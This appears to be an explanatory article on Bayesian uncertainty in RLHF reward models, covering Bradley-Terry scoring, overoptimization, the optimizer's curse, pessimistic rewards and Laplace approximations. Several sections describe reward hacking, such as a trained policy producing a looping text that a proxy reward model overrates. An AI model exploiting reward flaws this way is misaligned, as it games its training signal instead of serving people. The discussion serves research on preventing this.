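# Bayesian uncertainty in reinforcement learning from human feedback: choosing actions on which there is little data

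## How RLHF scores responses, and why some are barely tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any response. Training then moves the language model towards responses with high scores. The reward model is trained on a tiny fraction of the responses the language model could write, so it has to score many that are unlike any a person has rated. It gives these a single number, just as it does for familiar responses. Bayesian approaches replace that number with a probability distribution, which should be wide where data are scarce. A system could then avoid a response it has little information about, try it, or ask a person to rate it.

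Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy" and treat it as a probability distribution over actions, given a prompt or situation. An action is a whole response for a chat model, or a step such as a tool call for an agent, which is a model that uses tools such as a browser or a terminal.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the method for statisticians and divides it into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers that people wrote. The resulting model usually serves as the reference policy, and later training stays close to it. Demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer, so developers next collect comparisons, in which people choose the better of two answers.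 This is often much easier than writing an ideal answer.

The survey takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source. The user prefers the second answer. The label records only which response the user preferred, not how strongly or whether the accuracy or the advice was the reason.

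The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y) and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response changes none of the probabilities. A score of 7 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

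To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then adjust the parameters to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximizing the average of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the dataset. This procedure returns only one function, although another might fit the comparisons equally well and give a very different score to a response that appears in none of them.

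In the last stage the reward model takes the place of the people. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the responses that the new policy writes. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy seldom produced. The coefficient β sets the price of that movement. The best policy under this objective has a known form:

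π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimal policy multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that early large RLHF systems used, approaches this policy through many small updates. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the same equation so that developers can fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

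Because the score enters through an exponential, errors in it can greatly change the policy. Suppose a worthless response is a million times rarer than a good one under the reference policy, and the reward model wrongly scores it seven points higher. With β = 0.5, the worthless response's probability relative to the good one is multiplied by exp(14), about 1.2 million, so the optimal policy writes it slightly more often than the good one. With β = 1, the factor is only about 1,100 and the response stays rare. A larger β therefore protects against such errors, but it also holds back real improvements.

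Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without retraining the policy. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n on the resulting KL divergence from the reference policy. The bound is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Experimenters often use best-of-n alongside reinforcement learning or in its place, because increasing n optimizes harder against the reward model without another training run.

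### Where learned reward models remain in use

Much reinforcement learning in 2026 does not use a reward model. Developers can instead base the reward on a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known one or runs tests on code. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes this switch as an attempt to prevent reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, and finds it suited to tasks that are easy to verify. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, but notes that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way. Developers still use learned reward models for it. According to *RLAR* (2026), industry still widely regards training a reward model as the most reliable way to approximate human preference. Agent training can combine these methods. The system in *AgentOmnia* (2026) scores each attempt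 at a task with a rule-based check, a model that applies a written rubric, or both.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured what each kind of reward contributes. They trained copies of one 4-billion-parameter model, each on 5,000 prompts and with the same optimizer. Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers judged by another language model, from 4.3% to 61.2%. Training on mathematics prompts with an automatic check raised it to 29.9%. The two runs scored almost the same on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, at 79.2% and 79.8%. They set β to zero throughout, which removed the KL penalty from the objective, so current practice does not always include this safeguard from the textbook formula.

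### Why the ratings cover so little

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments from which it builds text, a language model can produce about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the responses that people could label. A reward model therefore generalizes from rated responses to unrated ones that share their features. This works well for responses similar to the rated ones, but the scores for less similar responses are extrapolations that nobody has checked.

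Training then worsens coverage, which is how well the rated data include the kinds of action a policy would take. The rated responses typically come from the reference policy or one close to it. Optimization raises the probability of the responses that score highest, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it. Overestimates are most likely to survive where no comparison has corrected them, so optimization tends to move the policy out of distribution, towards responses unlike the reward model's training examples. Developers can collect new comparisons from the updated policy and refit the reward model during training, but this requires more human labour.

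When the drift goes far enough, true quality falls while the score continues to rise, which is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced human judgement with a gold reward model, a stronger model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

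Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are constants fitted for each setting. Both curves rise, peak and fall. They derived the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. More comparisons and larger proxies gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance at any size. Adding a KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, with no measurable gain in gold score at a given d, although they warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

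If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selection would partly favor noise, but expected quality would still rise with the proxy score. The fall in the gold score therefore needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues expect that out-of-distribution failures are mostly responsible. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length even where longer answers are no longer better. Their experiment treats the gold model as the truth, so it cannot capture cases in which people's labels misrepresent what those people want.

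Yang and colleagues give an example of an overoptimized response. Asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, a policy after long training produced a loop of phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. The proxy scored it 7.1 and the gold model −0.9. The two models may use different scales, so the gap between these scores is not meaningful by itself. But over the whole run, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score collapsed after a few thousand steps. A fine-tuned policy would hardly ever write such a text at the start of this training, so annotators would have had almost no chance to mark it down. Yang and colleagues took the case as a reason to build a reward model with error bars.

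Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of dataset size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a deliberately simple model in which every response has an independent Gaussian quality with standard deviation σ. In this model, a comparison gives information only about the two responses compared, so the best estimate for every other response is still the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which a fraction p are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N Gaussian draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) in expectation, so no method of learning from the labels can achieve an expected improvement above σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), which grows slowly with M. A KL budget of K separately limits the improvement to σ√(2K).

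Real reward models generalize between responses, so the prediction needed a test. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the general flattening. Increasing the number of comparisons five-hundredfold raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. These experiments used best-of-n and an idealized reweighting of sampled responses, with no human labels or actual policy training. If the law also holds in those settings, extra labelling will expand the tested region slowly, which makes it more useful to know where that region ends.

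### What a posterior would measure

Bayesian statistics begins with a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses, and reweights each hypothesis by how probable it makes the observed data. The reweighted distribution is the posterior. In RLHF, a hypothesis can be one complete setting of a reward model's parameters, and the data are the comparisons. The settings with substantial posterior weight should give similar scores to a response that resembles many rated ones. They might score the looping text about compliance very differently, because few comparisons bear on it. The standard deviation of the score across the posterior measures this disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that an ordinary reward model with a single output provides no such measure.

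A reward model supplies probabilities through the Bradley-Terry formula, but these are ambiguous. A prediction of 50% may mean that people split evenly between two responses, or that the model has no basis for a prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness and disagreement in the labels. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and is the only one of the two that more data would reduce. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, attributes epistemic uncertainty to training on a finite dataset from the vast domain of natural language. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) simulates aleatoric uncertainty by reversing the winner and loser in some training pairs, and epistemic uncertainty by using samples from outside the training distribution. Whether it is worth asking people for more ratings depends on the kind of uncertainty. If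 annotators disagree because their values differ, more labels will measure the split more precisely but won't remove it.

An uncertainty estimate can itself be wrong. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among the comparisons to which it assigns 70%, the favoured response wins 70% of the time. The usual summary, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its size. Hahami and colleagues observe that standard labels make calibration harder, because a preference of 51% and one of 99% can produce the same recorded winner. Good calibration on an evaluation set is also weak evidence of good calibration on responses very different from those in the set. Much of this approach assumes that the size of the reward's error is bounded by a function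 of the uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. When a reward model is confidently wrong, its estimated uncertainty is low even though its error is large.

Uncertainty in RLHF can also be about different things: what people prefer, what the policy should imitate, or what an action will cause. Most Bayesian work on RLHF concerns preferences and places its posterior over reward models. A posterior over policies can instead represent uncertainty about how a trusted person would act in a situation that no demonstration contains. The spread of a single policy's own probabilities does not represent this uncertainty, since a model may give ten greetings equal probability simply because all ten are acceptable. Uncertainty about what an action will cause hardly appears in the mathematics of chat. As Hahami and colleagues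 note, the next state of a text generator is fully determined by the text so far and the token it adds, so the reward is the relevant unknown. But an agent that deletes a file or sends a payment also changes things outside the text, and ratings of how good a result sounds may contain no information about whether the action will produce it.

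## What error bars change when choosing between a familiar and an untried action

A posterior describes the uncertainty about each action, but the system still needs a rule for choosing between them. The most common rule ignores the width of the error bars. Suppose a system can handle one kind of request in two ways, and a person approves or rejects each result. People have approved the familiar action 70 times in 100. They have seen the new action only twice and approved it both times.

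Each action has an unknown success rate. A uniform prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before any data arrive. After s successes in n trials, the posterior mean is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The familiar action, with 70 successes in 100 trials, has a posterior mean of 71/102, or 0.696, and a standard deviation of 0.045. The new action, with 2 successes in 2 trials, has a posterior mean of 3/4, or 0.75, and a standard deviation of 0.194. Because two trials are weak evidence, the prior lowers the new action's estimated success rate from 1.0 to 0.75, while it barely changes the familiar action's 0.70.

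### Rules for making the choice

A system that maximizes expected value picks the new action because its mean is higher, even though its error bar is four times as wide. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) shows why the width does not affect this choice. Regret is the best action's reward minus the chosen action's reward. The best action's reward does not depend on what the system chooses, so minimizing expected regret under the posterior is equivalent to maximizing the posterior mean. In the example, the expected regret is 0.060 for the new action and 0.114 for the familiar one.

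Risk aversion does not change a one-time choice between actions that can only be approved or rejected. With two possible outcomes, an action's posterior mean is the probability that its next attempt will be approved. Anyone who prefers approval should prefer the action with the higher probability, however bad a rejection would be.

The width of the error bars starts to matter when a system will use the same action many times. Over 100 further uses, the posterior predicts about 75 approvals for the new action, with a standard deviation of 20, and about 70 for the familiar one, with a standard deviation of 6. A developer who could not tolerate a 50% success rate might reasonably prefer the familiar action. RLHF resembles this case because a trained policy applies what it has learned in many conversations.

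Pessimism penalizes uncertainty by subtracting k standard deviations from each action's mean. With k = 1, the familiar action scores 0.651 and the new one 0.556, so the familiar action is chosen, as it would be for any k above about 0.36. Optimism adds the standard deviations instead, which favors actions that might be very good. Thompson sampling draws one success rate for each action from its posterior and picks the action with the higher draw.

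| Rule | Familiar action | New action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | 0.700 | 1.000 | New |
| Expected value | 0.696 | 0.750 | New |
| Pessimism, k = 1 | 0.651 | 0.556 | Familiar |
| Optimism, k = 1 | 0.741 | 0.944 | New |
| Thompson sampling | chosen 34% of the time | chosen 66% of the time | Random |

Optimism and Thompson sampling make most sense for a system that learns from its own actions. If the new action is poor, a few failures will lower its estimated mean and narrow its error bar, and the system will stop choosing it. Without feedback after the choice, this correction can't happen, and optimism just favors actions with little data.

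### When it is worth asking first

A system can also gather evidence before it commits itself. Suppose it gets one free trial of the new action, whose result a person judges but which has no other consequences. The posterior gives a 75% chance of success, which would raise the new action's mean to 0.8. A failure would lower the mean to 0.6, and the system would switch to the familiar action. Its expected success rate after the trial is therefore

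0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.696 = 0.774

Without the trial, the chosen action's expected success rate is 0.75, so the trial adds about 0.024 expected successes to one later choice. If the system will use the chosen action 1,000 times, the trial adds about 24 expected successes, and asking a person is worthwhile as long as the effort of asking matters less than those successes.

The upper limit on the value of more data is the value of perfect information, which *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) defines as E[max f] − max E[f]. This is the average result of choosing with full knowledge minus the best average result available now. For the two actions it is 0.810 − 0.75, or 0.060, which equals the expected regret of picking the new action. A single trial provides about 40% of this value.

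One more trial of the familiar action would have no value, because whatever the result, its mean would stay below 0.75 and the system would still choose the new action. It would take 23 successes in a row to change the decision. Information is valuable for a choice only if it could change that choice, so a wide error bar is not by itself a reason to ask. An action with no trials has a mean of 0.5 and a very wide posterior, but one success would raise its mean only to 0.667, still below the familiar action's 0.696. A single trial of it therefore has no value either, but a pair of trials is worth about 0.018, because two successes would raise its mean above the familiar action's. A system that considers questions one at a time can miss the value of the pair.

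Noisy labels make a trial of the new action less valuable. If the person misreports the result one time in five, the trial's value falls from 0.024 to less than 0.004, because a rejection is then weak evidence and brings the new action's mean only just below the familiar action's.

### The optimizer's curse

The new action came out ahead partly because of a perfect record that could easily be luck. Smith and Winkler (2006) described the general problem in *The optimizer's curse*. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked. In their illustration, three options are each worth zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. With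 30 options it is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. For best-of-n sampling with 1,000 equally good responses and independent errors, it would be about 3.2 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulations confirms that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart.

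Gelman (2026) points out in a post also called *The optimizer's curse* that overestimating the action with the highest estimate does not necessarily mean choosing badly. If all the estimates are equally noisy, a correction shrinks them by the same proportion towards the same average, so their order stays the same. The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others.

*The best cause will disappoint you*, a February 2026 post by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, simulates this case for a charity choosing between 30 projects. The projects' true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved. The estimation error had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half of the projects and 200 for the other, more speculative half. When the charity picked the project with the highest raw estimate, it chose a speculative one 93% of the time, and its choice between the best-looking project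 of each kind was wrong about 70% of the time.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior and rank the options by their posterior means. For normally distributed values and errors, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean. The weight on the estimate is

1 / (1 + (error standard deviation / true standard deviation)²)

The correction in titotal's simulation multiplies estimates by 0.8 for well-evidenced projects and by 0.2 for speculative ones, so a speculative project needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally. With this correction, the simulated charity chose a well-evidenced project 90% of the time, and its choice between the two kinds was right 75% of the time. The chosen project's estimate was no longer too high on average.

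The two-action example already uses this remedy, because its uniform prior lowered the estimate from 1.0 to 0.75. If the success rates of new actions really are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those that succeed twice in two trials have an average success rate of exactly 0.75. Choosing among many such actions adds no bias, because the posterior means already reflect all the data the choice depends on. A correct prior therefore removes the predictable disappointment, but it does not make the system prefer the familiar action.

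Whether this choice is a good one depends on the prior being right. Suppose that new actions succeed only a quarter of the time on average, with their rates following the distribution that a uniform prior gives after two failures. Those that succeed in both of two trials then have an average rate of 0.5, well below the familiar action's 0.696, but a system with the uniform prior will still estimate their rate at 0.75 and choose them. Much smaller changes to the prior can reverse the choice. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record lowers the new action's mean to 0.667 and the familiar action's to 0.692, so the expected-value rule switches to the familiar action. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), writing about online experiments at Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, also note that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior.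 They suggest that the sensitivity may be especially strong when the same data are used to pick a winner and to estimate its value.

Optimization also tends to lead a system out of distribution, where it has to rely heavily on its prior, as the *AISC team report* from the research programme AI Safety Camp observes. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, questions whether averaging over many imperfect measures escapes Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. Bayesian guarantees usually assume that one of the hypotheses is true. If none is, the posterior may never settle on accurate values. Checking estimates against outcomes can correct errors that a system meets often, but it offers little protection at extreme values that the system has rarely seen.

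As titotal notes, nobody observes the true spread of values or errors directly, and the calculation is sensitive to the tails of both distributions. Errors shared between options make the curse smaller, so a correction that assumes independent errors can be too large. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, finds that the best method for estimating the value of the selected options is not the best one for minimizing regret. A shrunken reward score may therefore predict quality well and still be a poor objective for training a policy.

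### Turning a distribution of scores into one reward

Reinforcement learning needs a single score for each response, even when the reward model has error bars. Averaging the usual RLHF objective over the posterior gives the mean score, because the reward enters that objective linearly. Hahami and colleagues derive two alternatives, one that raises the score of an uncertain response and one that lowers it. They call the resulting score the effective reward.

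The optimistic formula comes from rewriting reinforcement learning as a problem of inference. Imagine an event, "this response is optimal", whose probability is exp(r/β) when the reward r is known. To keep this below one, the derivation first shifts all rewards so that the highest possible reward is zero. When r is uncertain, the event's probability is the average of exp(r/β) over the posterior. Bayes' rule, with the reference policy π₀ as the prior, then gives

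π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · E[exp(r/β)]

This equals the usual optimal policy for a known reward R if

R_optimistic = β log E[exp(r/β)]

The exponential function curves upwards, so a possible score above the mean raises the average of the exponential more than a score equally far below the mean lowers it. The effective reward is therefore at least as high as the mean. A policy trained on it would favor responses whose rewards are uncertain, which is the opposite of what someone worried about overoptimization wants.

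The pessimistic formula imagines an adversary that replaces the posterior p with a less favourable distribution Q. The adversary pays a cost of β times the KL divergence of Q from p, and the effective reward is the lowest total it can reach:

R_pessimistic = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

Its best choice is to multiply p by exp(−r/β) and rescale, which shifts probability towards low scores. When this Q goes back into the expression, the terms containing r cancel and leave

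R_pessimistic = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

This is never above the mean. If the posterior is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(t·r) is exp(μt + σ²t²/2). Setting t to 1/β or −1/β turns the two formulas into

μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β)

Applied to the means and variances of the two actions, the pessimistic version picks the familiar action whenever β is below about 0.33.

Three familiar ways of combining the scores of an ensemble (several reward models trained for the same task) are special cases of the pessimistic formula. As β grows very large, the penalty on the adversary's changes becomes too high for it to change anything, and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears, and the result is the lowest score any model gives. The third method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which matches the formula exactly if the posterior is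 Gaussian and the multiple is 1/(2β). Earlier researchers had tuned this multiple by trial and error.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −3. The scores have a mean of 1 and a variance of 4.

| β | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Gaussian shortcut, μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.78 | −1.42 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | −2.84 | −19.00 |

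At β = 10 the exact pessimistic formula and the shortcut almost agree. At β = 0.1 the exact value of −2.84 is close to the lower of the two scores, while the shortcut gives −19, far below any model's score. Hahami and colleagues point out this failure but still recommend the shortcut as the default for small ensembles, because a few models give poor estimates of a distribution's finer shape. Even the variance has a relative error of about 71% with five models. In small samples, a single very low score can also dominate the exact formula when β is low.

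The example also illustrates Demski's complaint that averaging gives only a weak incentive to hedge. If all ten models scored a second, unremarkable response at 0.5, the mean would still favor the disputed response. A choice that is terrible under a minority of hypotheses can win if it offers a moderate gain under the rest. A commenter on Demski's essay replied that losing something important should lower the score steeply, which the average would reflect. If the two dissenting models scored the response at −10 instead of −3, its mean would fall to −0.4 and the unremarkable response would win. Averaging is therefore a safeguard only if the dissenting models get the size of the loss roughly right.

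Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary as for the KL penalty on the policy, so developers have one less setting to tune. They acknowledge that the two serve different purposes and need not be equal. With a shared value, weakening the KL penalty automatically makes the reward more pessimistic. That may be a sensible default, but it becomes extreme when developers drop the penalty entirely, as Yin and colleagues did, because the formula then reduces to the minimum. Hahami and colleagues' paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so it remains open whether the recommended coefficient works better than a tuned one. They suspect that tuning has partly been compensating for poorly calibrated variances, in which case a fixed coefficient would remove a useful correction.

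### What the comparisons must cover

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that pessimism can succeed where the best-fit reward model fails. They assume that the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ is a known list of features of the response and θ contains one unknown weight for each feature. In a language model, the features could come from the network's last internal layer, which developers hold fixed while they fit the weights. Comparing two responses provides information about θ only through the difference between their features.

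Their proof uses an example with four actions, two relevant features, and true weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

People compare A with B in all but one of n comparisons, and B with C in the last one. A and B share the first feature, so only the comparison of B with C provides information about that feature's weight. Although C is better, the Bradley-Terry model gives B a 27% chance of winning. If B wins, the best-fit reward model assigns the first feature a positive weight, and a policy that maximizes the fitted score will usually choose A or B, losing about one point compared with D. Zhu and colleagues show that the expected loss stays at 0.1 or more however many times people compare A with B.

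The pessimistic method considers every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data, scores each policy by its lowest value under any of those weights, and picks the policy with the highest score. A and B now score badly because the first feature's weight could well be negative. D scores well, although nobody has compared it with anything, because it differs from C by exactly the second feature. A and B also differ by exactly that feature, and people have judged that difference n − 1 times. With high probability, the loss now shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

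If the true weights are among those considered, a policy's worst-case score cannot exceed its true value. The method picks the policy with the highest worst-case score, so that policy's true value is at least the best policy's worst-case score. The loss from choosing it over the best policy therefore cannot exceed the gap between the best policy's true value and its worst-case score. The width of the error bars on bad actions does not affect this limit.

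For d features and a chosen failure probability δ, the bound is roughly

loss ≤ constant × √((d + log(1/δ))/n) × coverage term

The coverage term, which Zhu and colleagues call a concentratability coefficient, is small when the comparisons often vary the features that distinguish the best policy's actions. Halving the bound requires four times as many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage. The bound also holds relative to any other policy, so if the data don't cover the best policy, a pessimistic method can still perform close to the best policy they do cover.

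Because comparisons reveal only differences between scores, coverage must be measured relative to a reference point. Suppose the only two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). No comparison between them can reveal the weight of the first feature, so the error bar on either response's absolute score can be arbitrarily wide. But the choice depends only on the second feature, which the comparisons do cover. A penalty based on uncertainty in raw scores may therefore count against a response because of uncertainty that doesn't affect the decision. Subtracting a fixed feature vector from every response removes this irrelevant uncertainty, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

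These guarantees depend heavily on the linear model. The constant grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' bound on the estimation error includes a term that does not vanish with more data. If the features fail to distinguish a good response from a bad one that resembles it, the method will also indicate good coverage where there is none. The procedure may not work directly with a neural network, so Zhu and colleagues suggest substitutes, including penalties that keep the policy close to the original model. They see their analysis as a theoretical justification for such penalties, but Gao and colleagues' results with a KL penalty give this substitute less support than the theorem might suggest.

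### What pessimism gives up

Under the uniform prior, the new action has a 66% chance of being better than the familiar one. A pessimistic system with k = 1 rejects it anyway and gives up 0.054 in expected success rate on each choice. The loss can continue indefinitely, because the system never tries the new action and so the action's record stays at two successes in two trials. If the system knew both success rates and always used the better action, its average success rate would be 0.810, compared with 0.696 for always using the familiar one.

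Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that methods that keep the distribution of selected responses close to the base model's are too conservative in practice and block better responses that are only slightly out of distribution. A distributional constraint penalizes unfamiliar responses whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Yu and colleagues prefer to subtract a separate uncertainty estimate from each response's score, so that an unfamiliar response can still be selected if its advantage is large enough. How often this pessimism rejects good responses then depends on the quality of the estimate. If the estimate is high for every unusual response, good new ideas will be penalized along with nonsense.

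Whether to choose the familiar action depends on how far one trusts the prior. If the uniform prior is right, choosing the familiar action sacrifices 0.054. If new actions are as poor as in the earlier case, where those with two successes in two trials average 0.5, choosing the new action sacrifices 0.196. The familiar action is therefore the better choice if the probability of the worse case, given the two successes, exceeds about 22%. An expected-value maximizer could accept pessimism on these grounds, as a rough allowance for a prior that may be too generous. The allowance should be larger for responses that reinforcement learning found by searching for high scores than for responses that a person suggested, because the search favors responses that the reward model overrates.

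If a person can judge the new action before the system relies on it, asking them can limit the loss. The system could keep using the familiar action while it sends examples of the new one for approval. Two more approvals would raise the new action's pessimistic score from 0.556 to 0.692, above the familiar action's 0.651. If the first answer were a rejection, the new action's mean would fall to 0.6, and the system would choose the familiar action even under the expected-value rule.

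## A single reward model with a posterior: the Laplace approximation

A pessimistic rule needs a standard deviation for every response, but an ordinary reward model gives only a score. The Laplace approximation supplies the standard deviation without retraining the model. It measures how far the weights could move before the model fits the comparisons noticeably worse, and how much that would change a response's score.

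### Error bars for the last layer

The simplest version uses the linear model for which Zhu and colleagues proved their guarantees. The score is r = w · z, where the network's features z are fixed and only the weights w of its last layer, the linear head, are uncertain.

The prior gives each weight a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, so a larger λ expresses a stronger belief that the weights are small. Each comparison i then contributes a difference dᵢ, the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. Up to a constant, the log of the posterior is

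Σ log σ(w · dᵢ) − (λ/2)|w|²

The best-fit weights ŵ maximize this expression. The exact posterior has no simple formula, so the Laplace approximation replaces the log posterior near its peak with a quadratic function that has the same height and curvature. A distribution whose logarithm is quadratic is a Gaussian. This one has mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹, where

H = λI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ

and pᵢ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the recorded choice. H is large in directions where moving the weights would quickly spoil the fit. The variance of a response's score is then

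variance = zᵀH⁻¹z

The Laplace approximation is easy to check with one weight, one comparison and λ = 1. If the chosen response has one unit more of the feature, the approximation gives the weight a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.90, compared with exact values of 0.41 and 0.91. This check isn't possible for a network with millions of weights. The posterior of such a network may also have several peaks, and the approximation describes only one of them.

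In an example with two features and λ = 1, people have made 400 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. Their choices were close to even, so each comparison adds about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the first entry of H, and the total is H = diag(101, 1). A response with features (1, 0) has a variance of 1/101 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A response with features (0, 1) has a standard deviation of 1.0, the same as under the prior, because the comparisons provide no information about the second weight. Under pessimism with k = 1, the second response needs a mean score 0.90 higher than the first's to be chosen.

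Another 400 comparisons of the same kind would reduce the first standard deviation to 0.07 and leave the second at 1.0. Just 100 near-even comparisons that vary the second feature would reduce the second to 0.20. One-sided comparisons are less informative because a choice the model already predicts with 95% probability adds only 0.0475 to H.

### When a new response looks familiar to the network

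The variance formula depends on a response only through its features. Suppose the first feature measures how formal the tone is, and people have compared many formal answers. The looping text about compliance and integrity is also formal. If the network gives it the features (1, 0), the standard deviation of its reward is also 0.10, even though nobody has rated anything like it.

The data determine the weight precisely, but the features don't capture the difference between the looping text and ordinary formal answers. More comparisons of ordinary formal answers would therefore narrow the error bar on the looping text even further.

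Training can cause this problem, because a feature does not lower the loss if it only separates responses that the reward model never has to compare. Pretraining counteracts it, because a network that has learned to predict text probably represents repetition somewhere, whether or not that helped it predict the ratings. How well the method works therefore depends on how much of that information reaches z.

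### From the last layer to LoRA weights

Treating more of the network's weights as uncertain makes it possible to detect more kinds of unfamiliar responses. But the matrix H has one row and one column for every uncertain weight, so if all the weights in a 70-million-weight reward model were uncertain, H would have about 5 × 10^15 entries.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of weights that training changes. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ of the pretrained network and adds a correction BA, the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one:

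new output = W₀a + BAa

where a is the layer's input. If W₀ has 512 rows and 512 columns, it contains 262,144 weights. A correction of rank 8, meaning that B has eight columns and A has eight rows, contains only 8,192. The posterior then covers these corrections and treats the frozen weights as certain.

The score is no longer a linear function of the uncertain weights, so the method linearizes the network around its best fit. If g(x, y) is the gradient, which lists how much the score changes per small change in each LoRA weight, then

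r(x, y) ≈ r_fit(x, y) + g(x, y) · (θ − θ_fit)

variance = g(x, y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x, y)

This is the formula for the linear head with g in place of z. The mean is still the ordinary reward model's score. A response gets a wide error bar if its score is sensitive to changes in the weights that the comparisons hardly constrain. The earlier failure can still occur if an unfamiliar response has almost the same gradient as familiar ones, but the gradient covers many layers, so it preserves more distinctions than the last layer alone.

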